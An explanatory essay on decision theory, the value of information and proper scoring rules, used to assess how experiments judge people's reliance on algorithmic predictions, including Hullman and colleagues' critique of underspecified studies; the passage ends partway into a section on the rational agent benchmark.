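# When People Make the Best Use of Algorithmic Advice: Decision-Theoretic Models and the Value of Information

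## Expected utility, signals and the value of information

Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation that a computer program gives to a person who then makes the decision. For example, a doctor may see a model's estimate of the chance that a patient will return to hospital, or a traveller may see a predicted delay before booking a flight. The person can follow the advice, ignore it, or combine it with what else they know. To judge how good such decisions are, researchers need a standard that specifies the best possible use of the advice and how much the advice could have been worth to someone who used it that way.

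The standard comes from statistical decision theory, which economists, statisticians and philosophers all use. The theory applies in the same way to an algorithm's advice, a weather forecast, a blood test and a colleague's opinion, so a simple forecast is enough to introduce its tools.

### The parts of a decision problem

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) defines the parts of a decision problem for studies of people who make decisions with a prediction on a screen. The *state* is the uncertain fact on which the payoff depends. The person chooses an *action*, and a *payoff function* (called a scoring rule in this and many other papers) gives each action a score in each state. Before choosing, the person observes a *signal*, which is anything statistically related to the state. The *data-generating model*, which economists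 call an information structure, is the joint probability distribution of signals and states.

Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, uses the choice of whether to take an umbrella as her example. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and that the payoffs are these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 0 | −50 |
| Leave it at home | −100 | 0 |

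The 0.3 chance of rain is the *prior*, the probability of the state before any signal arrives. If the chance of rain is $p$, the average payoff is $-50(1-p)$ for carrying the umbrella and $-100p$ for leaving it at home, so carrying is better when $p$ exceeds 1/3. At 0.3, the walker should therefore leave the umbrella at home, for an average payoff of −30, against −35 for carrying it. This −30 is the *no-information baseline*, the best average payoff someone can get knowing only the prior.

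Weighting payoffs by probabilities in this way is called expected-utility maximisation, and the usual defence of it is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, Savage began with a person's preferences among acts and imposed a few consistency conditions on them, for instance that someone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. He proved that anyone who meets the conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility, with a single probability function over the states and a utility scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. (So it makes no difference that all the umbrella payoffs are zero or negative.)

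One of Savage's conditions is reasonable only if the action has no influence on the state. The umbrella example meets this requirement because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. A smoker deciding whether to quit could not use the length of his life as the state, because quitting may affect it, and would have to describe the problem differently.

### What a forecast is worth

The walker now gets a free forecast that predicts rain on 80% of rainy days and dry weather on 80% of dry days. It therefore predicts rain on 38% of all days: 24% that are rainy (0.3 × 0.8) and 14% that are dry (0.7 × 0.2).

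Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of a state once the signal is in. It divides the joint probability of signal and state by the total probability of the signal:

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{rain forecast})=\frac{0.24}{0.24+0.14}\approx 0.63$$

After a prediction of dry weather, the same calculation gives a probability of rain of 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. The threshold of 1/3 lies between the two posteriors, so the ideal walker carries the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain. The walker still carries it unnecessarily on 14% of days, with a payoff of −50, and gets wet on 6% of days, with a payoff of −100. The average payoff is therefore −7 − 6 = −13.

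The *value of information* is the rise in the ideal agent's expected payoff when it receives the signal. Here the payoff rises from −30 to −13, so the forecast is worth 17. If the payoffs are money and the walker does not mind risk, 17 is the most the walker should pay for it. A perfect forecast would raise the expected payoff to 0, so it is worth 30, the most any signal about the weather can be worth in this decision.

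Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers running experiments should judge a person's choice by whether it maximised the expected score given what the person could see, not by the outcome. For example, carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry is not in itself a mistake.

If a symmetrical forecast of this kind is right with probability $q$, the expected loss from following it is $100\times0.3(1-q)+50\times0.7(1-q)$, or $65(1-q)$. The forecast's value is therefore $65q-35$, or zero if that number is negative. The break-even accuracy is about 53.8%. A forecast that is right 53% of the time carries some information, since a prediction of rain raises the chance of rain from 30% to 32.6%. But 32.6% is still below 1/3, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home whatever the forecast, and the forecast has no value.

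Accuracy by itself is a poor guide to value. A forecast that always predicts dry weather is right on 70% of days and worth nothing, while a symmetrical forecast that is right on only 60% of days is worth 4. A forecast's value also depends on the prior. In a desert where it rains one day in fifty, the 80% forecast has no value for this decision, because the chance of rain is below 8% even after a prediction of rain.

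Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general formula. Write $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff of action $a$ in state $\theta$, and $s$ for the signal:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

In the first term, the agent sees the signal and picks the best action for the resulting posterior, and the payoff is averaged over all possible signals. In the second term, the agent picks one action using only the prior.

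The value of several signals together need not equal the sum of their separate values. One of Liang's exercises has two equally likely states, a payoff of 1 for matching the state, and a signal that is right three times in four. The first reading is worth 1/4. A second, independent reading adds nothing, because if it agrees with the first, the best action stays the same, and if it disagrees, the odds return to even and neither action is better. For the umbrella, a second independent forecast with 80% accuracy raises the payoff only from −13 to −12.2, so it is worth 0.8 to someone who already has the first.

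### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

The value of information is never negative for an ideal agent, because the agent can always disregard a signal. The full argument uses the next table, which splits the expected payoff of each action between the two possible forecasts and weights every payoff by the joint probability of that weather and that forecast.

| | Rain forecast | Dry forecast | Total |
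|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −7 | −28 | −35 |
| Leave it at home | −24 | −6 | −30 |

Someone who decides without the forecast has to choose a row and accept its total, and the better total is −30. Someone who sees the forecast can take the better entry in each column, −7 and −6. The best entries of the columns, added together, can never come to less than the total of any one row. In symbols, if $f(j,k)$ is the entry for action $j$ and signal $k$, then

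$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k f(j,k)$$

The two sides are equal exactly when some single action is best in every column, which is what happens with the 53% forecast.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through its steps. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view of probability, a horse has one chance of winning relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot, and both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that a person with coherent preferences expects to do at least as well by looking at more evidence before deciding, provided that looking is free. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Savage gave his own proof in 1954, and Torsell traces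 a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) goes further and credits her with the definition of the value of evidence on which the later results rest.

The guarantee concerns averages, computed with the agent's own probabilities, so on any given day a good forecast can lead to a worse outcome than no forecast. It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Pettigrew notes that it can fail under some rival theories of rational choice, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version. *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for them. Such an agent might say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 40%.

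Most importantly, the theorem covers only people who use the signal correctly. A walker who takes the 53% forecast at face value, carrying an umbrella whenever it predicts rain, averages −30.55, which is slightly worse than if they had never seen the forecast. Informative advice can also cause much larger losses.

### Comparing signals across decisions

All the values so far are for one payoff function. Sometimes we can call one signal better than another without specifying the payoffs.

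Suppose the walker gets the 80% forecast from a neighbour, who at random reports the opposite one time in ten. The neighbour's report is then right 74% of the time. In matrix form, with a row for each state and a column for each report:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.74&0.26\\0.26&0.74\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix describes the forecast, and the second describes the neighbour's slips, which depend on the forecast but not on the weather. A signal made by adding noise to another in this way is called a *garbling* of it. The neighbour's report is worth 13.1 to the walker, while the forecast itself is worth 17.

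The neighbour's report could not have been worth more than the forecast itself, to this walker or to anyone else. Someone who hears the forecast directly could imitate the neighbour's mistakes by rolling a ten-sided die, and so can follow any strategy available to someone who relies on the neighbour.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked whether the reverse also holds. He called signals "experiments", and counted one experiment as more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, it let the statistician reach every pattern of expected losses that the other allowed. He proved that an experiment is more informative than any garbling of it, but proved the converse only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave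 a new proof that removed that restriction.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern form of Blackwell's theorem, which states that signal B is a garbling of signal A if and only if every Bayesian agent, whatever the prior and the payoffs, does at least as well with A as with B. The "if" half is the surprising one, because it implies that when B is not a garbling of A, B is more valuable than A in some decision, however poor B may look.

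Most pairs of signals fall into this unranked territory, and it is easy to build an example. Take a barometer that never misses rain but gives a false alarm on 40% of dry days, and a radar that never gives a false alarm but misses 40% of rainy days. Then take two walkers. Getting wet costs the first walker 100, as before. The second has a manuscript in an open bag, and getting wet costs 500. The best average payoffs are:

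| | No signal | Barometer | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting wet costs 100 | −30 | −14 | −12 |
| Getting wet costs 500 | −35 | −14 | −35 |

The radar is right on 88% of days and the barometer on only 72%, and the walker without a manuscript should prefer the radar. But the radar is useless to the walker with a manuscript. Even when it shows no rain, there is a 15% chance of a soaking, which is too much to risk, so this walker carries the umbrella every day with or without the radar.

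It is often impossible to say which of two algorithms is the better adviser until someone specifies the payoffs. Analysts cannot always do this, and critics of decision theory often object that no agreed payoff function exists. Hullman replies that an analyst can try several plausible payoff functions, or a whole class of them, and see whether the conclusion changes. She adds that a researcher who thinks no payoff function or ground truth could be defined should not be evaluating the decisions.

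A signal can be a garbling of another by Blackwell's criterion and still add information to it. The neighbour's report adds nothing for a walker who has already heard the 80% forecast. But suppose a separate forecaster is also right 74% of the time and makes errors that are independent of that forecast's errors. This forecaster has the same matrix as the neighbour, so the two are equally informative by Blackwell's criterion, but the forecaster does add information to the 80% forecast. When that forecast is for rain, the independent forecaster moves the chance of rain from 63% to either 83% or 38%. Neither figure changes what the original walker does, but someone who carries an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not would leave it at home at 38%. Liang makes the same point with normally distributed measurement errors. So even if an algorithm's predictions are better than a person's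 for every conceivable decision, the person may still have something to add.

### Scoring reported probabilities

Many studies ask people for a probability instead of an action, so they need a payoff function for probabilities. Some plausible payoff functions give people a reason to report a probability they don't believe. Suppose a person who believes that the chance of rain is 0.3 reports $r$ and loses the absolute difference between $r$ and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is $0.3+0.4r$, so the best report is 0.

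A *proper scoring rule* removes this temptation. By the definition in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The standard example is the quadratic or Brier score, which squares the distance. A person who believes $p$ and reports $r$ then expects to lose

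$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

The person cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $r=p$. With a belief of 0.3, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, and a report of 0 has an expected loss of 0.30. In the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*, Ziegel traces the result to meteorology, where Brier showed in 1950 that forecasters cannot improve their expected quadratic score by misreporting their beliefs. Some authors treat the score as a loss, as here, and others negate it so that higher is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery gave better forecasts higher scores, but most later work treats the score as a loss.

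Any ordinary decision also yields a proper scoring rule. Hullman and colleagues describe the construction, which scores a reported probability by the payoff of whichever action would be best if that probability were true. In the umbrella example, every report above 1/3 gets the payoffs of carrying the umbrella, and every report below 1/3 gets the payoffs of leaving it. Honest reporting is still a best policy under this rule, but it is no longer the only one, since reports of 0.5 and 0.9 get the same score.

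The choice between such rules affects how much a signal appears to be worth. Under the umbrella payoffs, the 53% forecast has a value of zero. Under the Brier score, its value is about 0.0006 (compared with about 0.067 for the 80% forecast), because the score rewards any shift of belief in the right direction, even if the shift would not change whether anyone carries an umbrella. A study that scores probabilities can therefore find value in advice that is of no use for the decision people face.

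### A standard for choices, or a prediction of them

The model above describes an ideal agent. It can be used as a *normative* standard, which gives the choice that a person with these payoffs and this information ought to make, or as a *descriptive* prediction that people actually choose this way. Disputes about the model often come from confusing these two uses.

Expected utility theory has done badly as a prediction of how people choose. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Maurice Allais's 1953 work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reviews. Allais asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain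 $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

No set of utilities can produce that pair of answers. The first pair of options is the second with an extra 89% chance of $1 million added to both options, and adding the same thing to both cannot change which has the higher expected utility. In a 1974 experiment, 17 of 29 subjects gave those answers. Expected utility is no longer generally accepted as a description of how people choose, though it still has wide support as a standard for how they should choose.

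The model can still serve as a normative standard despite these findings. Hullman argues that researchers need such a standard to measure how people depart from it. She accepts that people have limited information and limited capacity to process it, but researchers seldom know how limited. She would therefore start from an upper bound that researchers understand and measure how far people fall below it. Studies of algorithmic advice use the model mainly in this way, to compute a *rational benchmark*, which is the expected payoff of an ideal agent with the same signals as the person.

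Some philosophers criticize the norm because they see nothing irrational in Allais's pair of choices. They argue that missing a certain million is worse than missing a long shot. If they are right, the person's payoffs depend on more than the money, and the analyst wrote down the wrong payoff function. The same problem arises in the umbrella example. An observer who sees someone carry an umbrella every day, and who assumes a loss of 100 from getting wet, will record an average loss of 5 a day against the no-information baseline. But if the person has a manuscript in their bag, getting wet is worse than the observer assumed, and carrying the umbrella every day involves no loss.

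## When a study gives people enough information to choose optimally

An observer who misjudges the walker's payoffs records losses that never happened. An experimenter can avoid this, because she sets the payoffs herself and can announce them before the first trial. In studies of algorithmic advice, experimenters often leave out the payoffs or something else that participants would need. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that such omissions undermine many published conclusions about how badly people use the advice. (They first posted the paper in 2024 as *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*.)

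Their criterion is that researchers can fault a study's participants only if an ideal agent with the same information could have found the best action. This agent reads the display perfectly and reasons without error, but knows only what the researchers have told the participants. If even this agent would have to guess at part of the problem, a participant may have scored poorly only because they guessed differently from the researchers.

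A study that fails the criterion can't show that participants made biased decisions, but it can still support other conclusions. If a researcher gives an algorithm to a random half of the participants and that half decides more accurately, she can conclude that the algorithm raised accuracy, but not that the other half made biased decisions if she scored them on information she never gave them.

The criterion applies to any experiment in which the state varies between trials and the researcher can score everyone's choices in the same way. It excludes, for example, studies of how people feel about a music recommendation. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered ai*, made an uncertain state part of the definition of a decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in the comments that people also make decisions under certainty. Hullman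 replied that in an experiment of this kind one can treat the state as uncertain before each trial, even if the display then fully reveals it.

### What participants need to know

The main example of Hullman and colleagues is a person who decides whether to book a flight after seeing an algorithm's prediction of whether it will be late. The payoffs, which could be in dollars, are:

| | On time | Late |
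|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Do not book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If the chance of a delay is $p$, the expected payoff is $0.5-1.5p$ for booking and $-0.5+1.3p$ for declining. The two are equal at $p=1/2.8$, so the best policy is to book when $p$ is below about 36%.

Participants couldn't work out that figure if they were told only to make good booking decisions. Without the table, one participant might book whenever a delay is less likely than not, and another only when a delay is very unlikely. Participants therefore need to know the possible states, the available actions and the payoff of each action in each state. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to give a payoff rule even when nobody's pay depends on the score, because participants without a stated goal will make up their own.

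Participants also need a way to convert the signal into a probability. Suppose the model flags 80% of late flights and clears 80% of on-time flights, and the experimenter tells participants only that it is 80% accurate. If half of all flights are late, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of being late, and the participant should decline it. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is 0.08/0.26, or 31%, and the participant should book. Participants see the same instructions and screen in both cases, but the best action is different.

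The experimenter can supply the missing information by telling participants how often flights are late and how the predictions relate to delays. She can also show them a set of past flights with predictions and outcomes, then compare their choices with those of an ideal agent that learned from the same set. Or the display can give the probability of a delay, so that participants don't need the prior. Feedback after each trial also helps, but participants learn very little from a single flight. The ideal agent learns from feedback too, so its best choice may change during the experiment.

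Finally, the researcher should analyse choices with the same payoff rule that she gave to participants. If a flight has a 40% chance of being late, declining it is worth 0.02 under the payoffs above and booking it is worth −0.10, so a participant who understands the task declines. A researcher who scores decisions as right or wrong will mark that participant wrong whenever the flight is on time, which happens 60% of the time. Hullman and colleagues allow one exception. If participants report probabilities under a proper scoring rule, the researcher can assume that the reports are honest and score them with a different proper rule afterwards.

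### What a confidence score tells participants

Hullman and colleagues then describe an imaginary study with a less obvious fault. Five hundred participants each decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is late or decline one that is on time. They see the flight's features, the model's prediction, and a number between 50% and 100% labeled "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the model is right on 80% of these flights, but not how many flights are late. A randomly chosen group also sees an explanation of how the features contributed to the prediction. This group follows wrong predictions more often than the others, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

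Hullman and colleagues reject that conclusion. In their set-up, the confidence score is the probability that the model is correct given the flight's features alone, without the prediction. They argue that a participant therefore can't turn "late, 70%" into a chance of delay without knowing more about the data-generating model. They propose showing the probability that the model is correct given both the features and the prediction, and telling participants that this is what the score means.

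Taken literally, this objection fails for most prediction models. An ordinary classifier gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so the features $x$ already fix the prediction $\hat y=f(x)$. Conditioning on the prediction as well then adds nothing:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=P(\text{correct}\mid x,\hat y)\quad\text{if }\hat y=f(x)$$

If the score is the probability of a correct prediction given all the features, a prediction of "late, 70%" means a 70% chance of a delay, and the participant needs no prior.

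The objection does apply when the score is less specific than that, as it usually is. The paper's footnote defines calibration as requiring only that, among cases with the same displayed score, the model is right about as often as the score indicates. A model that is right on 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones could display "80%" for every flight and meet this definition. As the earlier example showed, a flagged flight then has anything from a 31% to an 80% chance of being late, depending on how common delays are. The same problem arises if the model uses features that the score leaves out, or if its output is partly random.

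In an experiment from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, with the help of an AI recommendation. The AI was right about 76% of the faces overall, 73% of those it called over 21, and 80% of those it called under 21. These rates are close because half of the people were over 21. If only one in ten had been over 21, and the AI had kept the same error rate for each age group, its "over 21" judgments would have been right only about 24% of the time.

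Even when the score is a good posterior probability, a participant who reads "the model's confidence in its prediction" can't tell what the probability is conditional on. This is the stronger of Hullman and colleagues' two objections because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

### Four ways to fall short

When participants have enough information, a researcher can ask where they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four losses, which follow the ideal agent's steps. *Prior loss* comes from starting with the wrong probability for the state. *Receiver loss* comes from failing to extract the information in the display. *Updating loss* comes from departing from Bayes' rule when combining the prior with that information. *Optimisation loss* comes from failing to choose the best action given the resulting belief. It includes lapses of attention and slips in entering an answer.

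Some numbers help to show what these losses look like in data. Let one flight in five be late, let the model flag 80% of late flights and clear 80% of punctual ones, and let the payoffs be those in the table above. A flagged flight then has a 50% chance of being late and a cleared flight 6%. The ideal agent books only cleared flights and averages 0.328 per flight. Without the prediction it would book everything and average 0.2, so the prediction is worth 0.128. Four participants each make one mistake:

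| Loss | The participant's mistake | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Thinks that one flight in ten is late, and so puts a flagged flight at 31% | 0.200 |
| Receiver | Misreads one prediction in ten | 0.258 |
| Updating | Knows that one in five is late, but moves only to 30% for a flagged flight | 0.200 |
| Optimisation | Arrives at 50%, but books any flight with at least an even chance of being on time | 0.200 |

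The participants with prior, updating and optimisation loss book the same flights and lose the whole value of the prediction, so a researcher who sees only their bookings can't tell them apart. She would have to ask them to estimate the chance of a delay, once before they see the prediction, which separates 10% from 20%, and again afterwards, which separates 30% from 50%. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking such questions, and they consider estimating each loss without bias a largely open problem.

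Some errors don't affect payoffs. A participant who ignores how common delays are might estimate that a flagged flight has an 80% chance of delay, when the correct figure is 50%. That error is large, but it doesn't change the payoff here because declining is the best action at either probability.

People may also misunderstand the task, however carefully the experimenter describes it. Misunderstanding can contribute to all four losses, so any test for a particular bias also tests whether participants understood the instructions. The problem gets much worse when the instructions leave something out, because each participant fills in the gaps differently and the researcher can't separate those differences from differences in skill. Hullman calls this "heterogeneity by design" in her blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024).

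### Well-specified tasks that still teach little

Hullman and colleagues imagine another study, this one about election forecasts. Each participant is given a party to support and sees forecasts for ten elections, as a table, a static graphic or an animation. For each election, participants say whether they would vote. Voting costs nothing, and they earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulation of the election. The animation makes people's decisions to vote most sensitive to how close the race is, and the imaginary researchers conclude that it leads to better voting decisions.

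The simulation, however, takes no account of whether the participant votes. Whoever wins, voting and staying at home give the participant the same payoff, so neither can be a mistake. The instructions don't make this clear, and some participants will assume their votes count, as they would in a real election. Those participants think their action affects the state, whereas the standard model assumes it doesn't.

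The researchers could fix the task by charging 25 cents for a vote, raising the prize for a win to 50 cents, and explaining how the simulation works. The task would then have a best policy, which is never to vote. But the share of people who vote would measure how many misunderstood the task, and the researchers wanted to learn about political engagement. Hullman and colleagues conclude that giving participants enough information is necessary for a meaningful experiment but not sufficient.

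The imaginary flight study could have a similar weakness. Suppose again that one flight in five is late and that the model is right 80% of the time for both late and on-time flights. A participant who books all 20 flights without looking at the screen can expect to make four errors, which cost $2. So can a participant who always follows the model. Unless the features or the confidence scores add something, the prediction is worth nothing at these payoffs, and researchers can't tell how well people use it from how often they follow it.

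Hullman and colleagues recommend checking how much a signal is worth before recruiting anyone, by simulating the ideal agent with and without it. They add that when participants hardly respond to monetary incentives, the reason may be that the signals have little value, so consulting them earns little. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) extend the approach to explanations of a model's output. They first ask how well any agent with the explanation could do on a specified decision.

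### How many studies meet the standard

To see how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues took a random sample of 46 experiments from a survey of research on AI-assisted decisions. They describe the sample as covering 2018 to 2021, although their list includes a few older papers. Seven of the 46 dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or taste in films, for which the framework has no use. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. The table shows how many of them gave participants enough information to find the best response:

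| Enough information? | Studies |
|---|---|
| In every condition | 7 |
| In some conditions only | 3 |
| Unclear from the paper | 4 |
| No | 25 |

Only 10 of the 39 (26%) met the criterion in at least one condition. Another 25 (64%) clearly failed, and four were unclear. If those four also failed, the failure rate would be 74%.

Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same payoff rule to pay participants and to analyse their choices, and the appendix shows that just four of those also gave enough information in every condition. Fourteen studies paid every participant the same amount regardless of their answers. Researchers also commonly treated 100% accuracy as attainable when even a perfect reasoner would have made errors. Others told participants the model's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

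These counts depend on judgement. Two of the authors divided the papers between them and discussed the difficult ones, so many papers probably had only one coder. Hullman reported in 2024 that the count in the first version of the paper was 6 of 35. That version started with the same number of papers but set aside 11 instead of seven. The overall finding barely changed between versions.

The coding is lenient about flat pay, under which every answer earns the same. The coding guide counts flat pay as an unambiguous payoff rule, so a study that uses it could count as well specified. But Hullman and colleagues say of the voting study that a choice with no effect on the payoff is not a well-defined decision problem. According to the appendix, one of the four studies that passed both tests had flat pay, so a stricter reading of their argument would leave three.

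*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), the most similar later audit, looked only at incentives. It reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decisions with crowd workers, published up to November 2023. Only 52 mention a bonus, and some of those bonuses rewarded completion or luck instead of good decisions. Eight papers don't mention incentives at all, and only five discuss how the researchers explained them to participants. In one, the researchers promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everybody. The review drew partly on the same survey as the earlier audit, so the two are not independent, but the newer papers don't suggest that reporting had become much more careful.

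Researchers still judge people's reliance on advice by whether the advice turned out to be right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen report "over-reliance", which means accepting wrong advice, and 16 report the accuracy of final decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment with 240 participants, defines appropriate reliance as making a correct final decision.

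These measures can count optimal decisions as failures. In the example where one flight in five is late, the ideal agent follows every prediction because nothing on the screen distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. It therefore accepts every wrong prediction and shows the highest possible rate of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis, by contrast, don't consider it appropriate to accept all the advice of a highly accurate system. They say that people who do so may perform well but are merely complying. That criticism is fair if participants had some way to spot the errors. Outcome-based measures don't show whether they did, because that depends on the information in the experiment.

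### Objections to the standard

The ideal agent is a standard for judging people's decisions, not a prediction of them, so it can be used even though people don't reason like Bayesian agents. *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) raises the more serious objection that the normative model may be wrong for the task, in which case departing from it need not be irrational. Hullman and colleagues answer that anyone who rejects Bayesian decision theory should defend a replacement with equal rigour. This seems a reasonable demand in an experiment, where the experimenter has defined the task. But the payoff table can still omit something that matters to participants, such as their time. A person who saves ten seconds by ignoring a prediction worth 13 cents may be making a sensible trade.

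Some judgements about rationality do not require a well-specified decision problem. A psychologist gave an example in a comment on Jessica Hullman's (2023) post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*. He had asked people for the probability that Greece would leave the EU, that the UK would, that both would, and that at least one would. The first two answers should have the same sum as the last two, which he could check without giving anyone a payoff or knowing what would happen. He found that people's answers were consistent in this way, but inconsistent answers would have shown a flaw in reasoning. A well-specified decision problem is still necessary for saying which answer is the mistake and how much the mistake reduces the person's payoff, and the studies in the audit make claims of that sort.

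Some researchers doubt that fuller instructions change what people do, and a study by Kovach and colleagues provides some support for this. They told about half of their 377 participants how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group, and did not tell the rest. The two groups revised their beliefs in much the same way and ended up about equally accurate. Asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group said 68% on average, though they had read that it was 76%, and the others said 67%. Hullman had already argued that even if fuller instructions don't change behaviour, researchers can interpret answers as attempts to reach a good decision only if they have defined one. Kovach and colleagues note that when people don't know how an adviser produces its recommendations, there is no unique Bayesian benchmark without further assumptions. They mostly describe how people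 revised their beliefs, without scoring those revisions against one correct answer.

Explaining the payoffs in detail can make people's reports less accurate. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the exact chance that an urn was the red one and then asked them to report that chance. A version of the quadratic scoring rule determined their odds of winning $8. When the chance is 80%, a student who reports 80% wins 84% of the time, and one who reports 70% wins 83% of the time. Students who saw these incentives in numerical detail often reported a chance closer to 50% than the true one, while those who saw no numbers for the incentives misreported much less often and with no consistent bias.

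This finding is a problem for a rule that researchers must spell out every payoff. The coding guide of Hullman and colleagues requires a payoff rule that assigns a score to each possible answer, but their criterion requires only that an ideal agent can find the best action. Kovach and colleagues told participants that honest reports would maximise their chance of a bonus, and offered the details only after the experiment. An agent who believes that statement knows what to report, so the finding is less of a problem for the criterion than for the coding guide. The difficulty mainly arises when participants are scored on the probabilities they report. A table of four payoffs, like the one for flights, is much easier to explain.

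Another objection is that participants already have relevant knowledge, such as which flights tend to be late, so telling them may seem unnecessary. Hullman and colleagues reply that a researcher who relies on this knowledge is also grading people on how closely their beliefs match her dataset. Someone with accurate beliefs about real airports could score badly, and lose pay, because the sample was unusual. A better approach is to make the knowledge part of the problem. The researcher can ask for each person's own prediction before showing the algorithm's, and then treat both as signals when she estimates the benchmark. This captures only the knowledge that the prediction expresses. A prediction of "on time", for example, doesn't show whether the traveller had a strong or weak reason for it.

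Researchers also defend vague tasks as more realistic, since real travellers and voters don't get payoff tables. Hullman answers that real decision-makers have goals and beliefs, which they don't bring into the laboratory just because the task has a familiar subject. A recruiter who ranks CVs for an actual vacancy is trying to hire someone. If a researcher gives the same recruiter a pile of CVs and says only "rank these", the purpose of the ranking is unclear. Hullman suggests imagining a participant who cares only about the reward and answers arbitrarily when the instructions don't say how to earn it. If researchers couldn't interpret that participant's data, they shouldn't trust the data they have.

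Her argument shows that vague payoffs don't make a study realistic, but it doesn't show that precise ones do. Hullman and colleagues call any step from the laboratory to the world a leap of faith. They accept purely descriptive studies of what people value, as long as the researchers don't evaluate the decisions. A researcher could also use such a study to learn which payoffs matter in some setting, then give those payoffs to new participants. Learning the payoffs may be the hardest step in real institutions, where the analyst often can't observe people's aims.

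A last objection comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", the worry that giving people clear, explicit values to aim at narrows what they care about in harmful ways. Hullman and colleagues reply that responses to an underspecified experiment vary largely because people are guessing at the task, so researchers shouldn't mistake that variation for differences in values. This reply works for interpreting experiments, but it doesn't cover what happens if designers later choose between decision aids by how well people scored with them on a four-cell payoff table, then give the best-scoring one to people who also care about other things.

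## The rational benchmark and where people fall short of it

An experimenter can announce the payoffs, explain the prediction, and analyse people's choices by the same rule she used to pay them, and still not know whether their average score is good. The score also depends on how hard the task was and how much the prediction could help. For experiments on charts and other data displays, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposed calculating how an ideal agent would have scored in the same experiment and comparing people's score with that.

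### A scale for scores

Their worked example is the decision whether to salt a car park overnight. Leaving it unsalted on a night that freezes costs 100 points, salting it on a night that stays above freezing costs 10, and the other two combinations cost nothing. Salting is therefore the better choice when the chance of freezing exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. (Wu and colleagues put the threshold at 10%, which makes no difference here.) The expected low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual low tends to stray from 5°C, varies from night to night:

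| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.6% | No salt |
| 3°C | 4.8% | No salt |
| 4°C | 10.6% | Salt |
| 5°C | 15.9% | Salt |

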